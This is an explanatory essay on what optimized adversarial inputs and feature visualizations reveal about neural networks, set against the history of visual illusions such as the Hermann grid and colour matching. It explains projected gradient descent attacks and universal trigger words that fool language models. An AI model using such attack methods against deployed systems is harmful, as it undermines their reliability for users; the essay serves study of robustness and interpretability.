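# What optimized adversarial inputs reveal about how a model works, compared with visual illusions as evidence about human vision

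## Optimized inputs and the conclusions drawn from them

An optimized input is an input to a neural network found by a search that changes it step by step to raise or lower some quantity the network computes. The best-known kind is the adversarial example, an input changed so that the network errs even though the correct answer stays the same. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) gives a standard case, a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice. Such inputs are a security problem, but many researchers also treat them as evidence. They reason that if a faint pattern makes a network label a pig an airliner, studying the pattern should teach us something about how the network recognizes pigs. Vision scientists have reasoned from visual illusions in much the same way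 for more than a century, and some of their best-known conclusions later proved wrong.

### How the search works

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For an image classifier, the input list holds the brightness of each colour at each pixel, and the output list holds one score per category. Layers of simple units compute the output from the input. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The result, u(x) = ReLU(Wx + b), is the unit's activation. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers.

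Those adjustments depend on the gradient, a list of slopes showing how fast the loss would rise if each adjustable number increased slightly. Training adjusts the weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed, computes a slope for each pixel of the input, and changes the pixels in the direction that increases the loss.

The attacker also needs to limit how much the image changes, since otherwise the search could replace the pig with an airliner. The change added to the image is the perturbation, δ, and the limit on its size is ε. An L2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the old image and the new one, so changing one pixel more leaves less room to change the others. An L∞ limit (read "L-infinity") caps the change to each pixel separately, so every pixel can change by up to ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fooled the image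 classifier GoogLeNet with an L∞ limit of 0.007, which matches the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

The standard way to run the search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual test of a network's robustness. Under an L∞ limit it goes like this:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within ε of it.
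2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a small fixed step α, up if its slope is positive and down if its slope is negative.
4. If a pixel has drifted more than ε from its original value, put it back at the edge of the allowed range. (This is the "projection".)
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the loss no longer rises.

As a formula, with x⁰ for the original image:

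xᵗ⁺¹ = clip( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss), x⁰ − ε, x⁰ + ε )

With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 goes to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 if its slope stays positive. It then stays at 0.53 however many more steps the search takes.

The search has many answers. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points around each image, using handwritten digits and small photographs. The final losses were nearly equal, but the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another, as random directions would be. So for any perturbation a researcher studies for clues about the network, many others would have done the same damage while looking nothing like it.

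An input counts as an adversarial example only if the attack leaves the correct answer unchanged. With photographs, researchers generally assume that it does as long as ε is small. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided this assumption in part of their work by inventing a task in which the correct label is the group of inputs with the largest sum. They could then recompute the correct label after each attack and discard any attack that had changed it.

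### Searching for what activates a unit

Researchers can also optimize an input for its effect on one part of the network, regardless of the network's answer. In feature visualization, the search usually starts from random noise and changes the image to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as a text being in French. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the network's activations, meaning a fixed proportion of activity across many units. The same search can target a direction as easily as a single unit.

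Text is made of separate tokens (words or pieces of words) that cannot be changed by small amounts, so the search uses the gradient only to estimate which token swaps would help. It then runs the model on the promising swaps, keeps the best and repeats. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) combines this procedure with other ways of proposing tokens.

Instead of searching for an optimized input, people often look through a large dataset for whatever activates the unit most. But properties often occur together in real data. Cardoso and colleagues point out that if every text on some subject in the dataset is in French, it is hard to tell whether the unit responds to the subject or to the language. A search can build an input that has only one of those properties. However, the same researchers found that the starting text strongly affected whether a simpler search found a strongly activating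 input at all, so a failed search is weak evidence that no such input exists.

With images, the plain version of the search mostly produces noise. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the journal Distill, describes the result as "a kind of neural network optical illusion", full of fine repetitive patterns that activate the unit strongly and don't occur in real photographs. Researchers therefore add constraints. They may penalize fine detail, shift and rotate the image slightly before each step so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up, or confine the search to images that a second, generative model can produce. The last method gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the generative model.

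The choice of constraint can change the conclusion. For one unit in GoogLeNet, an ordinary search produced an image with a pair of eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. Adding a term that rewards several images for differing from one another produced some images without eyes and one with upward curves, so fur texture was a better guess. Photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur.

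### A linear case worked by hand

The effect of the limit is easiest to see in a model with no hidden layers. Suppose its score is w·x, with w = (3, 1, −0.1). The gradient of the score is w at every input. The weights are the entire mechanism, so we can check exactly how much of it an attack recovers.

To raise the score as far as possible under an L2 limit of 1, the attacker changes each input in proportion to its weight, so the perturbation points along w. Dividing w by its length, √10.01 ≈ 3.16, gives a perturbation of about (0.95, 0.32, −0.03). Anyone shown that perturbation could read off the relative weights.

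An L∞ limit lets each input change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. The best perturbation therefore changes every input with a nonzero weight by the full ε, which here gives (ε, ε, −ε).

| Limit on the search | Best perturbation | Share of the rise in score from each input |
|---|---|---|
| L2, size 1 | (0.95, 0.32, −0.03) | 90%, 10%, 0.1% |
| L∞, size ε | (ε, ε, −ε) | 73%, 24%, 2.4% |

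The L∞ perturbation preserves only the signs of w. It moves the third input as far as the first, although the third input's weight is a thirtieth as large, so someone who saw only the perturbation would think the two were equally important. A limit on the sum of the absolute changes would mislead in the opposite way, because the best perturbation would be (1, 0, 0) and the second input would seem not to matter. Each of these attacks is optimal for the same model under its own limit.

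Goodfellow and colleagues tested the L∞ version on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. The perturbation was again the signs of the weights, and they note that a person would not readily connect it with 3s and 7s. They also explain why small changes have such a large effect. If a model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, the best L∞ perturbation shifts the score by ε·m·n. With a thousand inputs and an average weight size of 0.5, changing each input by at most 0.01 can shift the score by 5.

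Close to any given input, a deep network's output is also roughly a linear function, with the gradient in place of w. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, point out that researchers use this gradient both to explain the network's answer and to attack it. In an explanation, the gradient's large entries are read as marking the pixels that matter most to the current answer. For an attack, reversing the gradient's sign gives the direction in which to change the input. This overlap is a large part of why attacks look like a source of explanations.

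The linear approximation holds only locally. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that idea directly. ReLU networks are made of linear pieces joined at bends. The original image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, with significantly more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The hand-worked case is therefore a simplification, and a perturbation from a deep network is a less faithful record of the gradient than it is in that case. The point about limits doesn't depend on linearity, because PGD under an L∞ limit keeps only the sign of each slope at every step, whatever the network.

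### What a successful attack establishes

People draw at least three sorts of conclusion from an optimized input, and they need different evidence.

A *sensitivity claim* is that a particular change to the input changes the output. An *association claim* is that the model has learned to link an output with some pattern that a person can describe. A *mechanism claim* is that the model reaches its answers on ordinary inputs in a particular way. A successful attack by itself establishes only the sensitivity claim, because the only observations are the model's outputs before and after the change. In the linear case, the perturbation does raise the score by 4.1ε, but someone could wrongly infer a mechanism claim from the same attack, that the third input counts as much as the first.

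In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) attacked models that read two sentences and decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. They searched for a single word that would cause errors when placed in front of the second sentence of any pair. "Nobody" made one model label 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. Adding "nobody" changes what the sentence means, so it may also change the correct answer. But "championship" worked about as well, cutting the same model's accuracy on those pairs from 89% to under 0.1%, and it is hard to see how that word turns an entailment into a contradiction.

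The results so far show sensitivity, but to show an association, Wallace and colleagues had to look at the dataset. They ranked the words in the second sentences by how strongly each was associated with each label, and "nobody" ranked highest. They then took words that the dataset linked strongly with contradiction and tested them without any search. Putting "no" in front of the second sentence cut the accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%, and "tv" cut it to 1.45%. This is good evidence that the model had learned to link those words with contradiction. It doesn't show how the model handles ordinary sentence pairs that contain none of them, which a claim about mechanism would have to explain.

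In feature visualization, the gap between what activates a unit and how the unit normally works can be made arbitrarily wide. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a small circuit of units for each unit in the final layer of an image classifier, so that the layer's visualizations showed pictures the researchers had chosen. The classifier's accuracy on real photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The chosen pictures did activate the units, but they had no bearing on how the units processed photographs.

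### Visual illusions as the older case

An illusion supports the same kinds of inference. *Understanding human perception by human-made illusions* (Carbon, 2014) describes a horizontal bar of uniform grey on a background that runs from dark to light. The bar appears to run from light to dark. Anyone can confirm the sensitivity claim, that changing the background changes how the bar looks, by covering the background. Carbon also attributes the effect to a perceptual system that exaggerates contrast to separate objects from their backgrounds. That is a claim about how people see ordinary scenes, and the figure alone doesn't establish it.

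*Johann Joseph Oppel (1855) on Geometrical–Optical Illusions*, a translation with commentary, traces the rise of the systematic study of such figures to an 1855 article on figures in which people misjudge sizes and orientations, which Oppel published in the annual report of a Frankfurt physics club. People have found most illusions since then by noticing and drawing them. Johann Christian Poggendorff was looking at figures that a colleague had submitted to show something else when he found the illusion named after him, in which the two visible parts of a slanting line that passes behind a bar seem out of line with each other. A member of Richard Gregory's laboratory noticed the café wall illusion, in which the level lines between staggered rows of dark and light tiles seem to slope, on a café in Bristol.

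An attacker can use the system's gradients to search for the input that changes a chosen quantity most within a set limit, without having to notice anything first. The result is a grid of numbers that someone still has to describe in words. An illusion, by contrast, is recorded only because a person saw it and could draw it, so it tends to come with a rough description, such as "staggered tiles", and anyone can redraw it with one part changed. Selecting illusions by eye also introduces bias. *Geometrical illusions are not always where you think they are* points out that several researchers invented large numbers of illusory patterns, yet most of the theoretical debate has focused on a handful of famous ones.

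### Three views of what the errors expose

Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that after nearly a decade of research on adversarial examples there is "no consensus on the fundamental mechanism". There are three broad views, each with a counterpart in the study of illusions. The first is that errors reveal a system's internal format or wiring. Gorton and Lewis hold this view, attributing adversarial examples largely to superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. The second is that errors reveal regularities the system has learned. These include non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the right label in the data but that a small perturbation can reverse. The third and most sceptical view is that errors on artificial inputs are a poor guide to ordinary operation, and the findings of Geirhos and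 colleagues lend it support. The first two explanations can both be true of the same network, and Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability.

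## Illusions and colour matches as evidence of the eye's wiring

Colour matching is the outstanding example of errors in vision revealing the eye's wiring. People cannot tell apart certain mixtures of light that differ physically. From this, nineteenth-century researchers inferred that the eye has three types of colour receptor, roughly a hundred years before anyone measured the pigments inside them. Researchers later attributed the Hermann grid, a pattern in which dark smudges appear where pale lines cross, to the wiring of the retina. This explanation appeared in textbooks for decades, until researchers found that bending the lines slightly removes the smudges but leaves their supposed cause in place.

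### Counting receptors from colour matches

In a colour-matching experiment, an observer sees a test light beside a mixture of three coloured lights and adjusts the three until both sides look identical. People with normal colour vision can match any test light this way, although for some lights they have to move one of the three to the test side. With only two adjustable lights, they usually fail. Vision scientists call physically different stimuli that look identical *metamers*, and the term now also covers different inputs that a neural network treats as the same.

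Metamers exist because a cone, the type of receptor that serves daylight vision, responds in the same way to every photon it absorbs, whatever the wavelength. Davida Teller's *Linking Propositions* (1984; reprinted in Noë and Thompson's *Vision and Mind*, 2002) treats a cone as a device that counts these photons. A cone absorbs some wavelengths more readily than others, so a dim light at a wavelength it absorbs well can produce the same response as a bright light at a wavelength it absorbs badly. One type of cone therefore cannot separate colour from brightness, and the visual system can get information about wavelength only by comparing the responses of different types.

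To see how matches reveal the number of types, take an invented eye with two types of receptor, and lights that consist of three bands of wavelengths. Let s list the amount of light in each band, and let M hold one row of sensitivities for each receptor type:

M = [[2, 1, 0], [0, 1, 2]]

The receptors' responses are M s, and two lights match when M s₁ = M s₂. The lights (1, 2, 1) and (2, 0, 2) do:

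| Light | First receptor | Second receptor |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 1) | 2·1 + 1·2 + 0·1 = 4 | 0·1 + 1·2 + 2·1 = 4 |
| (2, 0, 2) | 2·2 + 1·0 + 0·2 = 4 | 0·2 + 1·0 + 2·2 = 4 |

The second light has nothing in the middle band, where the first is strongest, yet this eye cannot tell them apart. Their difference, (−1, 2, −1), produces no response in either receptor, so adding it to any light makes no change the eye can detect. Adding the same light to both matching lights also gives another match. For example, adding (0, 3, 1) gives (1, 5, 2) and (2, 3, 3), which both produce the responses (7, 9). Real colour matches still hold after such additions over a wide range of brightness, which is good evidence that the linear description is right.

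The lights in this example can vary in three independent ways, one of which makes no difference to the eye. The other two do, so the eye must have two types of receptor. For people with normal colour vision, the number of ways that make a difference is three, however many bands of wavelengths the experimenter uses.

The matches do not reveal the sensitivities of the individual receptors, however. Suppose the eye had these receptors instead:

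R = [[2, 2, 2], [2, 0, −2]]

Both lights now produce the responses (8, 0), so they still match. The first row of R is the sum of the rows of M, and the second row is their difference. Anyone who knows the responses of one eye can therefore calculate those of the other, so lights that match for one must match for the other. An eye described by T M also has the same matches, where T is any invertible matrix (one whose effect another matrix can reverse). Matches therefore determine the receptors only up to an invertible linear transformation.

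Physics rules out some of the alternatives. A pigment cannot absorb a negative number of photons, so the second row of R cannot describe a receptor, though it could describe a nerve cell that subtracts one receptor's signal from another's. But other alternatives remain, such as the receptors [[2, 2, 2], [2, 1, 0]], which have no negative sensitivities and predict exactly the same matches as M.

Colour-blind observers helped to settle the matter. Suppose someone with the invented eye lacks the second receptor type of M and has only (2, 1, 0). That person will confuse (1, 0, 0) with (0, 2, 0), since both produce a response of 2, while someone with both types can tell them apart. If the true receptors were those of R and the second were missing, the remaining one would be (2, 2, 2), and the person would confuse (1, 0, 0) with (0, 1, 0) instead. The extra confusions therefore reveal the sensitivity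 of the remaining receptor. In the 1880s Arthur König and Conrad Dieterici used this method to estimate the sensitivities of the human receptors. It assumes that colour-blind observers have lost one type and kept the others unchanged. In support of this, people with the common forms of colour blindness generally accept the matches that people with normal vision make.

Much later, in 1964, two American groups directly measured how much light single human cones absorb at each wavelength, and found three kinds of cone. In the 1980s, researchers recorded the electrical responses of single human cones and obtained sensitivity curves that accounted well for human colour matches. The matches had correctly indicated the number of receptor types, but researchers needed other evidence to identify the types.

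### The step from what people see to what neurons do

Any argument of this kind needs an assumption that connects a person's experience to the activity of neurons. In 1960 the physiologist Giles Brindley asked vision scientists to state that assumption, which he called a linking hypothesis, and he accepted only one of general scope. If two stimuli cause physically indistinguishable signals to travel from the sense organs to the brain, people must be unable to distinguish the resulting sensations. Teller later took a more tolerant approach. She sorted the assumptions that vision scientists actually use into families and asked how far each could be trusted. Four of them matter here:

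| Assumption | How secure it is |
|---|---|
| Identical neural signals mean identical sensations | Very secure, since later stages cannot restore lost information |
| Different sensations mean different neural signals | Equally secure, because it is logically equivalent to the first |
| Identical sensations mean identical neural signals | Plausible only if the signals may become identical at any stage of the visual system |
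| If a neural response looks like the percept, it explains the percept | Needs separate testing in each case |

The inference from colour matches to receptors uses the third assumption, which is weaker than the first two. Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013), in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*, argue that equal sensations allow no direct conclusion about brain states. They cite patients with central achromatopsia, who have lost colour vision through brain damage and may see two lights as the same colour even though the lights affect the cones differently. Teller avoids this problem by claiming only that the two signals become indistinguishable somewhere between the receptors and the neurons whose activity immediately underlies perception. She counted the discovery that colour vision needs only a few receptor types among the assumption's striking successes, and she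 knew of no case in which careful use of it had led to a false conclusion.

Colour matches alone don't show that information is lost at the receptors, because an eye with five receptor types could merge their signals into three later on. One reason to reject that possibility is that matches usually still hold after the observer looks at a moderately bright coloured light. Such a light makes some receptors less responsive than others, and this uneven change would upset the match if the signals were merged later.

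The third assumption is imperfect, but researchers can still use the second to test a theory of matching severely. A theory that specifies M predicts that people cannot distinguish any two lights for which M s₁ = M s₂. If even one observer could reliably tell (1, 2, 1) from (2, 0, 2), that would show that the invented eye did not have the receptors in M. Morgan and colleagues note that to show two lights are metamers, an experimenter has to find that observers do no better than chance at telling them apart. Observers don't need to describe what the lights look like. Brindley called such observations Class A and all others Class B.

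Illusions belong to Class B because they concern how something looks. Morgan and colleagues pass on a colleague's rule of thumb that a task is Class A if someone could train a pigeon to do it. A pigeon can learn to peck at the brighter of two patches, but training can't show whether a grey patch looks darker to it on a white background. A more basic problem is that no agreed rule connects "looks darker" with any state of any neuron. Two stimuli that send the brain the same signal must look the same, however the brain processes it. But a stimulus that sends a weaker signal need not look darker, because its appearance also depends on that processing.

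People's reports of what they see are also easy to shift. Morgan and colleagues asked people whether the middle of three blobs lay above or below the line through the other two. In one condition, they told observers to answer "up" whenever they were unsure. This moved the point at which "up" and "down" answers were equally common without making the answers less precise, so the results looked just like those of an illusion. A small apparent illusion can therefore come from how people answer when they are unsure. Morgan and colleagues don't think this casts doubt on illusions strong enough to make a large audience gasp.

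Teller's own example of a weak link concerns Mach bands, the illusory light and dark stripes that people see where a gradual change in brightness begins or ends. Several physiologists moved such a pattern across a cat's retina while recording from a ganglion cell, one of the cells that carry signals from the eye to the brain. Some of them found that the firing rate rose and fell in about the right places. Many textbooks concluded that ganglion cells cause Mach bands. That conclusion assumes that the pattern of firing across a row of cells matches the pattern of brightness that a person sees, and Teller raised three objections:

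- Nobody had checked whether the assumption held for other brightness effects, or whether the peaks in firing disappeared when people stopped seeing the bands.
- The recordings came from one cell at a time, so the argument needs a row of cells so alike that the small peaks would stand out against the differences between them.
- The retina is the first stage of a long process, and the explanation takes it for granted that no later stage changes the pattern. Teller called this the "nothing mucks it up" proviso.

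The first objection had merit. According to the website for Sinauer's textbook *Sensation & Perception*, the classic explanation cannot account for why Mach bands are less obvious at a sharp edge than at a gradual one.

Teller also objected to the idea of a feature detector, and her objection applies to feature visualization. Physiologists called many cells in the visual cortex line detectors because, among the stimuli they had tried, a line at a particular angle made the cell fire fastest. But nobody considers a cone that responds most to light of 570 nanometres a detector of that light, because a brighter light at another wavelength produces the same response. Teller recommended finding all the stimuli that produce each level of response. Peter Lennie and Anthony Movshon had done some of this in the cat's visual cortex, and she reports that gratings with different spacing, angle and contrast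 could produce identical responses in one cell. Feature visualization finds only what produces a unit's strongest responses. If other units in the network also use its moderate responses, the image that activates it most strongly is a poor summary of what it contributes.

### The Hermann grid and the retina

The physiologist Ludimar Hermann described his grid in 1870. Bach explains in *Grid Illusions, curved, Hermann Grid* that dark patches appear where white streets cross on a black background, except at the crossing one looks at directly. Hamburger, Dixon and Shapiro note that smudges also appear where black streets cross on a white background. Hermann took the effect as a sign that neighbouring parts of the retina influence one another.

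Günter Baumgartner gave the idea a precise form in 1960. He belonged to a group of physiologists in Freiburg that had been the first to record from a single neuron in a cat's visual cortex. Spillmann (1999) recalls in *From elements to perception* that the group assumed the responses of single cells correlate with what people see. One member, Otto-Joachim Grüsser, had stated in a 1956 dissertation that nobody could prove a causal connection between the two, but that researchers could assume a correspondence. The group therefore did state a linking assumption, but it was very general and left open which cells correspond to which experiences.

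Baumgartner's explanation relies on cells with a centre and a surround. A cell's receptive field is the area of the retina where light affects its firing. In many ganglion cells, light in the middle of this area increases the firing and light in the ring around it reduces the firing, an arrangement that physiologists call lateral inhibition. Bach sets out the argument:

1. When the centre of a cell's field lies on a crossing, the surround takes in four bright patches, one for each arm of the crossing.
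2. When the centre lies on a street between two crossings, the surround takes in only two bright patches.
3. The cell at the crossing therefore receives more inhibition and fires less.
4. Less firing means that the crossing looks darker.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a bright centre adds 10 to the response and each bright patch in the surround subtracts 1. The cell at the crossing then responds with 6 and the cell on the street with 8. Baumgartner measured a difference of this kind in real cells. The recordings do not test the fourth step, which is the linking assumption.

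The explanation also accounted for other facts about the grid. At the centre of gaze, receptive fields are so small that one fits inside a street, so a cell there receives the same light on a street as at a crossing. That would explain why the smudge disappears when one looks straight at it. Other ganglion cells have the opposite arrangement and fire less when light falls on their centres. According to the Illusions Index's entry *Hermann Grid*, these cells account for the version with the colours reversed.

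Baumgartner then used the illusion for measurement. The title of his 1960 paper describes an indirect way of determining the size of receptive fields in the human retina. The smudges should be strongest when the streets suit the size of the fields, and should fade in very wide streets, where a cell's whole field would lie in the white both at the crossing and away from it. *The Hermann Grid Illusion* (Spillmann, 1994) gives the later form of the rule, which is that a strong illusion requires streets as wide as the average receptive-field centre at that distance from the centre of gaze. By finding the best width at several distances, a researcher could map a living person's receptive fields without an electrode.

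Every size estimated this way assumes that Baumgartner was right about what causes the smudges. If something else causes them, the best width still correctly describes when people see them, but it isn't the size of anything in the retina. In 1994, Spillmann still thought lateral inhibition was the most plausible explanation, with some contribution from cells in the cortex.

### Bending the streets

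In *Stopping the Hermann grid illusion by simple sine distortion*, Geier, Sera and Bernath (2004) replaced the grid's straight streets with gently waving ones that still crossed at right angles. The smudges disappeared completely, even when the wave's amplitude was less than a tenth of its period. Measurements on 29 people supported the result.

On Baumgartner's account, this should have made no difference. A cell at a crossing still has four bright patches in its surround, and a cell on a street still has two. With the numbers used above, their responses are still 6 and 8, so the crossings should still look darker. Geier's *Stopping the Hermann grid illusion by sine distortion* points out that Baumgartner's hypothesis treats the extra inhibition as sufficient for people to see the spots. The wavy grid produces the extra inhibition, but people see no spots in it, so the inhibition cannot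 be sufficient.

Most experiments on an illusion remove the supposed cause and check whether the effect disappears too. This test is weaker than it seems, because changing a figure usually removes several things at once. If Geier had filled in the crossings with black, the smudges would have disappeared, as Baumgartner's theory predicts, but almost any other theory would have predicted the same result. Geier and colleagues instead kept the supposed cause and found a change that removed the smudges, when Baumgartner's theory clearly predicted that they would remain.

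Such a control is only as strong as the evidence that it preserves the proposed cause of the illusion. Here that evidence is a calculation, based on the grid's geometry, of how centre-surround cells would respond, so details of the drawing can matter. Bach had an interactive version of the wavy grid online for years before Geier pointed out that its streets did not cross at exact right angles, and Bach corrected it in 2025. The match doesn't need to be perfect, however, because small differences in the cells' responses would predict slightly weaker smudges, and people see no smudges at all.

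A defender of Baumgartner could reply that the difference in firing is necessary for the smudges even if it isn't sufficient, and that the brain passes it on only when the streets are straight. Schiller and Carvey (2005), in *The Hermann grid illusion revisited*, brought evidence that bears on this reply too:

- Changes to the grid that barely affect the supposed difference in the cells' responses can weaken or abolish the smudges.
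- Changes that do affect the supposed difference do not abolish the smudges.
- The receptive fields of real ganglion cells have a different spatial layout from the one that the theory assumes.

The first finding, like the wavy grid, counts against the idea that the difference in firing is sufficient, and the second counts against the idea that it is necessary. The third comes from looking directly at the cells, as did the evidence that confirmed the three cone types, but here it counts against the theory.

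One lecture slide in MIT's *The Neural Control of Vision*, from Schiller's laboratory, shows four grids in which centre and surround should oppose each other equally at the crossings, yet three of them have almost no smudges. Another slide lists further objections. The most damaging is that patterns which should increase the opposition between centre and surround weaken the illusion. A second objection is that the smudges survive a reversal of black and white, but this counts only against a version of the theory that relies on one kind of ganglion cell. A third is that the illusion appears over a large range of sizes and bar widths, which fits badly with the idea that the streets must match the receptive fields. However, according to *Jump Across the Gap! A New Type of Colour Spreading Illusion*, the ordinary illusion disappears when the streets are extremely wide.

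Schiller and Carvey proposed that the smudges arise in the primary visual cortex, in neurons they call S1 simple cells, which respond to edges at particular angles. According to the MIT slides, cells that prefer vertical or horizontal edges respond to the sides of the black squares, and the further a cell's preferred angle is from these, the less it responds. When the researchers add up the responses of these cells centred on the white areas, the total is greater at the crossings than along the streets between the squares. The cells signal darkness, so the crossings look darker. Because this theory depends on the angles of edges, it could at least accommodate an effect of bending them. But it still has to assume that more activity in these cells makes a place look darker, an assumption of the same form as Baumgartner's fourth step. Schiller and Carvey say only that the theory handles many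 of the facts they describe.

### After the textbook explanation

Geier later tried a similar control on another textbook case. In the Chevreul illusion, a row of uniform grey bands runs in steps from dark to light, and each band looks uneven, darker along the side next to its lighter neighbour. The usual explanation is again lateral inhibition, since that side of the band lies next to more light. Geier and Hudák (2011), in *Changing the Chevreul Illusion by a Background Luminance Ramp*, left the bands alone and changed only what lay behind them:

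| Background | Observers who saw uneven bands |
|---|---|
| Uniform grey | 14 of 23 |
| Gradual change from dark to light, in the same direction as the steps | 23 of 23 |
| Gradual change in the opposite direction | 0 of 23 |

If inhibition between neighbouring bands caused the unevenness, a change outside the bands should have had little effect on their middles. Inhibition could explain a change near the top and bottom edges of the bands, where light from the background surely reaches the surrounds of some receptive fields, but the illusion changed equally over the bands' whole height. When the researchers put a second, opposite background in a narrow frame around the bands, the frame determined what people saw, even at an average width of about half a degree of visual angle. They concluded that the edges of the figure control the effect over long distances, which is hard to reconcile with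 any explanation that treats each small region separately.

No new explanation of the Hermann grid has won general acceptance. Bach (2008), in *Die Hermann-Gitter-Täuschung*, called the classic explanation at least incomplete and thought a better one might come from an artificial neural network. The network was trained to judge the shade of surfaces under varying light, and it turned out to be subject to the illusion. Other researchers look for one mechanism behind many brightness illusions. Lerer, Supèr and Keil (2021), in *Dynamic decorrelation as a unifying principle*, built a model of the cortex that weakens signals from repetitive edges and strengthens those from unusual ones. With a single set of parameters, it predicts many such illusions, including some that plain lateral inhibition cannot explain, in which a patch looks closer in brightness to its surroundings than it is.

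Despite the evidence against the old explanation, *Bioplausible multiscale filtering in retino-cortical processing as a mechanism in perceptual grouping* still listed the Hermann grid in 2017 among the illusions with "commonly accepted explanations" that involve lateral inhibition. The explanation may have persisted partly because centre-surround cells exist. Physiologists found them with electrodes, so the failure of this explanation casts no doubt on them. The mistake was to treat the illusion as evidence of what these cells do for human vision.

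Researchers still use the logic of colour matching, and now apply it to more than colour. In *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026) examine models in which the eye and brain average a scene over areas that grow larger away from the centre of gaze. They do this by studying which physical differences between images people fail to notice, the kind of evidence Brindley considered safer.

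### A measure that followed a different effect

Many researchers measured the strength of the Hermann grid's smudges with the cancellation technique, which also had a problem. They placed a small light disk on a crossing and dimmed it until the observer could no longer see it. They reasoned that the disk disappears when its extra light just cancels the illusory darkness, so a stronger smudge should require a brighter disk.

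Howe and Livingstone (2007), in *The Use of the Cancellation Technique to Quantify the Hermann Grid Illusion*, tested this idea using Geier's discovery. They showed grids of grey streets on black to four experienced observers, one of them an author. All four saw smudges in the ordinary grid, and none saw any when the streets were wavy or had knot-like bends. If the technique measured the smudges, the observers should have detected a much dimmer disk in the distorted grids.

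In each trial, a disk appeared for about a seventh of a second to the left or right of where the observer was looking, and the observer said which side it was on. The researchers adjusted the disk's brightness until the observer answered correctly about 80% of the time. On a plain grey background, the disk had to be 4–9% brighter than its surroundings. On a crossing of the ordinary grid, it had to be significantly brighter. The wavy and knotted grids had no smudges at their crossings, but the brightness required there was not significantly lower than on the ordinary grid.

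With only four observers, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. Howe and Livingstone therefore considered whether smudges too faint to notice might remain in the distorted grids and still hide the disk. They measured how dark a spot on a grey background has to be before people can see it. An unnoticed smudge could be no darker than that, so it could raise the brightness needed to see the disk by no more than that amount. The actual increase was larger. They then removed the streets and left only the grey squares where the streets had crossed. The disk remained much harder to see than on a plain background.

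They concluded that earlier studies using the technique had measured another effect, the blanking phenomenon, in which a disk on a crossing becomes hard to see. The earlier measurements may have been careful and accurate, and they could have varied sensibly with the width of the streets or the distance from the centre of gaze, but fitting them doesn't support a theory of the smudges. The error was discovered only because someone had found a way to remove the smudges without removing the grid.

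Lateral inhibition also explains blanking poorly. A uniform grey background puts more light into a cell's surround than isolated grey squares on black do, so the theory predicts that the disk should be harder to see on the uniform background. Observers found it easier to see there. Howe and Livingstone suggest instead that people notice the disk by comparing contrasts, and that a small increase in contrast is hard to see when the grey squares already stand out strongly from the black. This does not explain why the disk was harder to see at a bend in a single grey line than in the middle of a straight one, although the amounts of grey and black around it were the same. For that, they cite a separate finding that people detect an item more easily when it lines up with its neighbours. They describe their account as an outline that needs a mathematical form and many more experiments before it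 can make quantitative predictions.

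## Attacks as evidence of how a network stores its features

The eye has only three types of cone for a whole spectrum of wavelengths. A layer of a neural network may similarly have more features to represent than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store such features in overlapping directions, and that an attacker can use the overlap to cause errors. If large networks do the same, attacks are evidence of how they store their features, and someone who knows how a network stores them should be able to work out the attack in advance.

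### How overlapping features interfere

A layer with n units has n dimensions, so at most n directions in it can all be at right angles to one another. If the layer stores more than n features, some of their directions must overlap. The overlap between two features is the dot product of their directions, vᵢ·vⱼ. If each direction has length 1, the overlap is 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.

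To read how active feature j is, the next layer can take the dot product of the whole layer's activations with vⱼ. Stevinson and colleagues write the result as:

readout of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over every other feature i

Here aⱼ is the feature's own activation. The rest is interference, the false signal that other active features add because their directions overlap with vⱼ.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. With five features, two dimensions and inputs in which most features were active, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring features are 72° apart and overlap by 0.31, so when one is fully active, each of its neighbours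 is reconstructed as 0.31 instead of 0. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU would correct this. The correction fails when both neighbours of an inactive feature are fully active, because the interference is then 0.62, but this rarely happens when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually zero.

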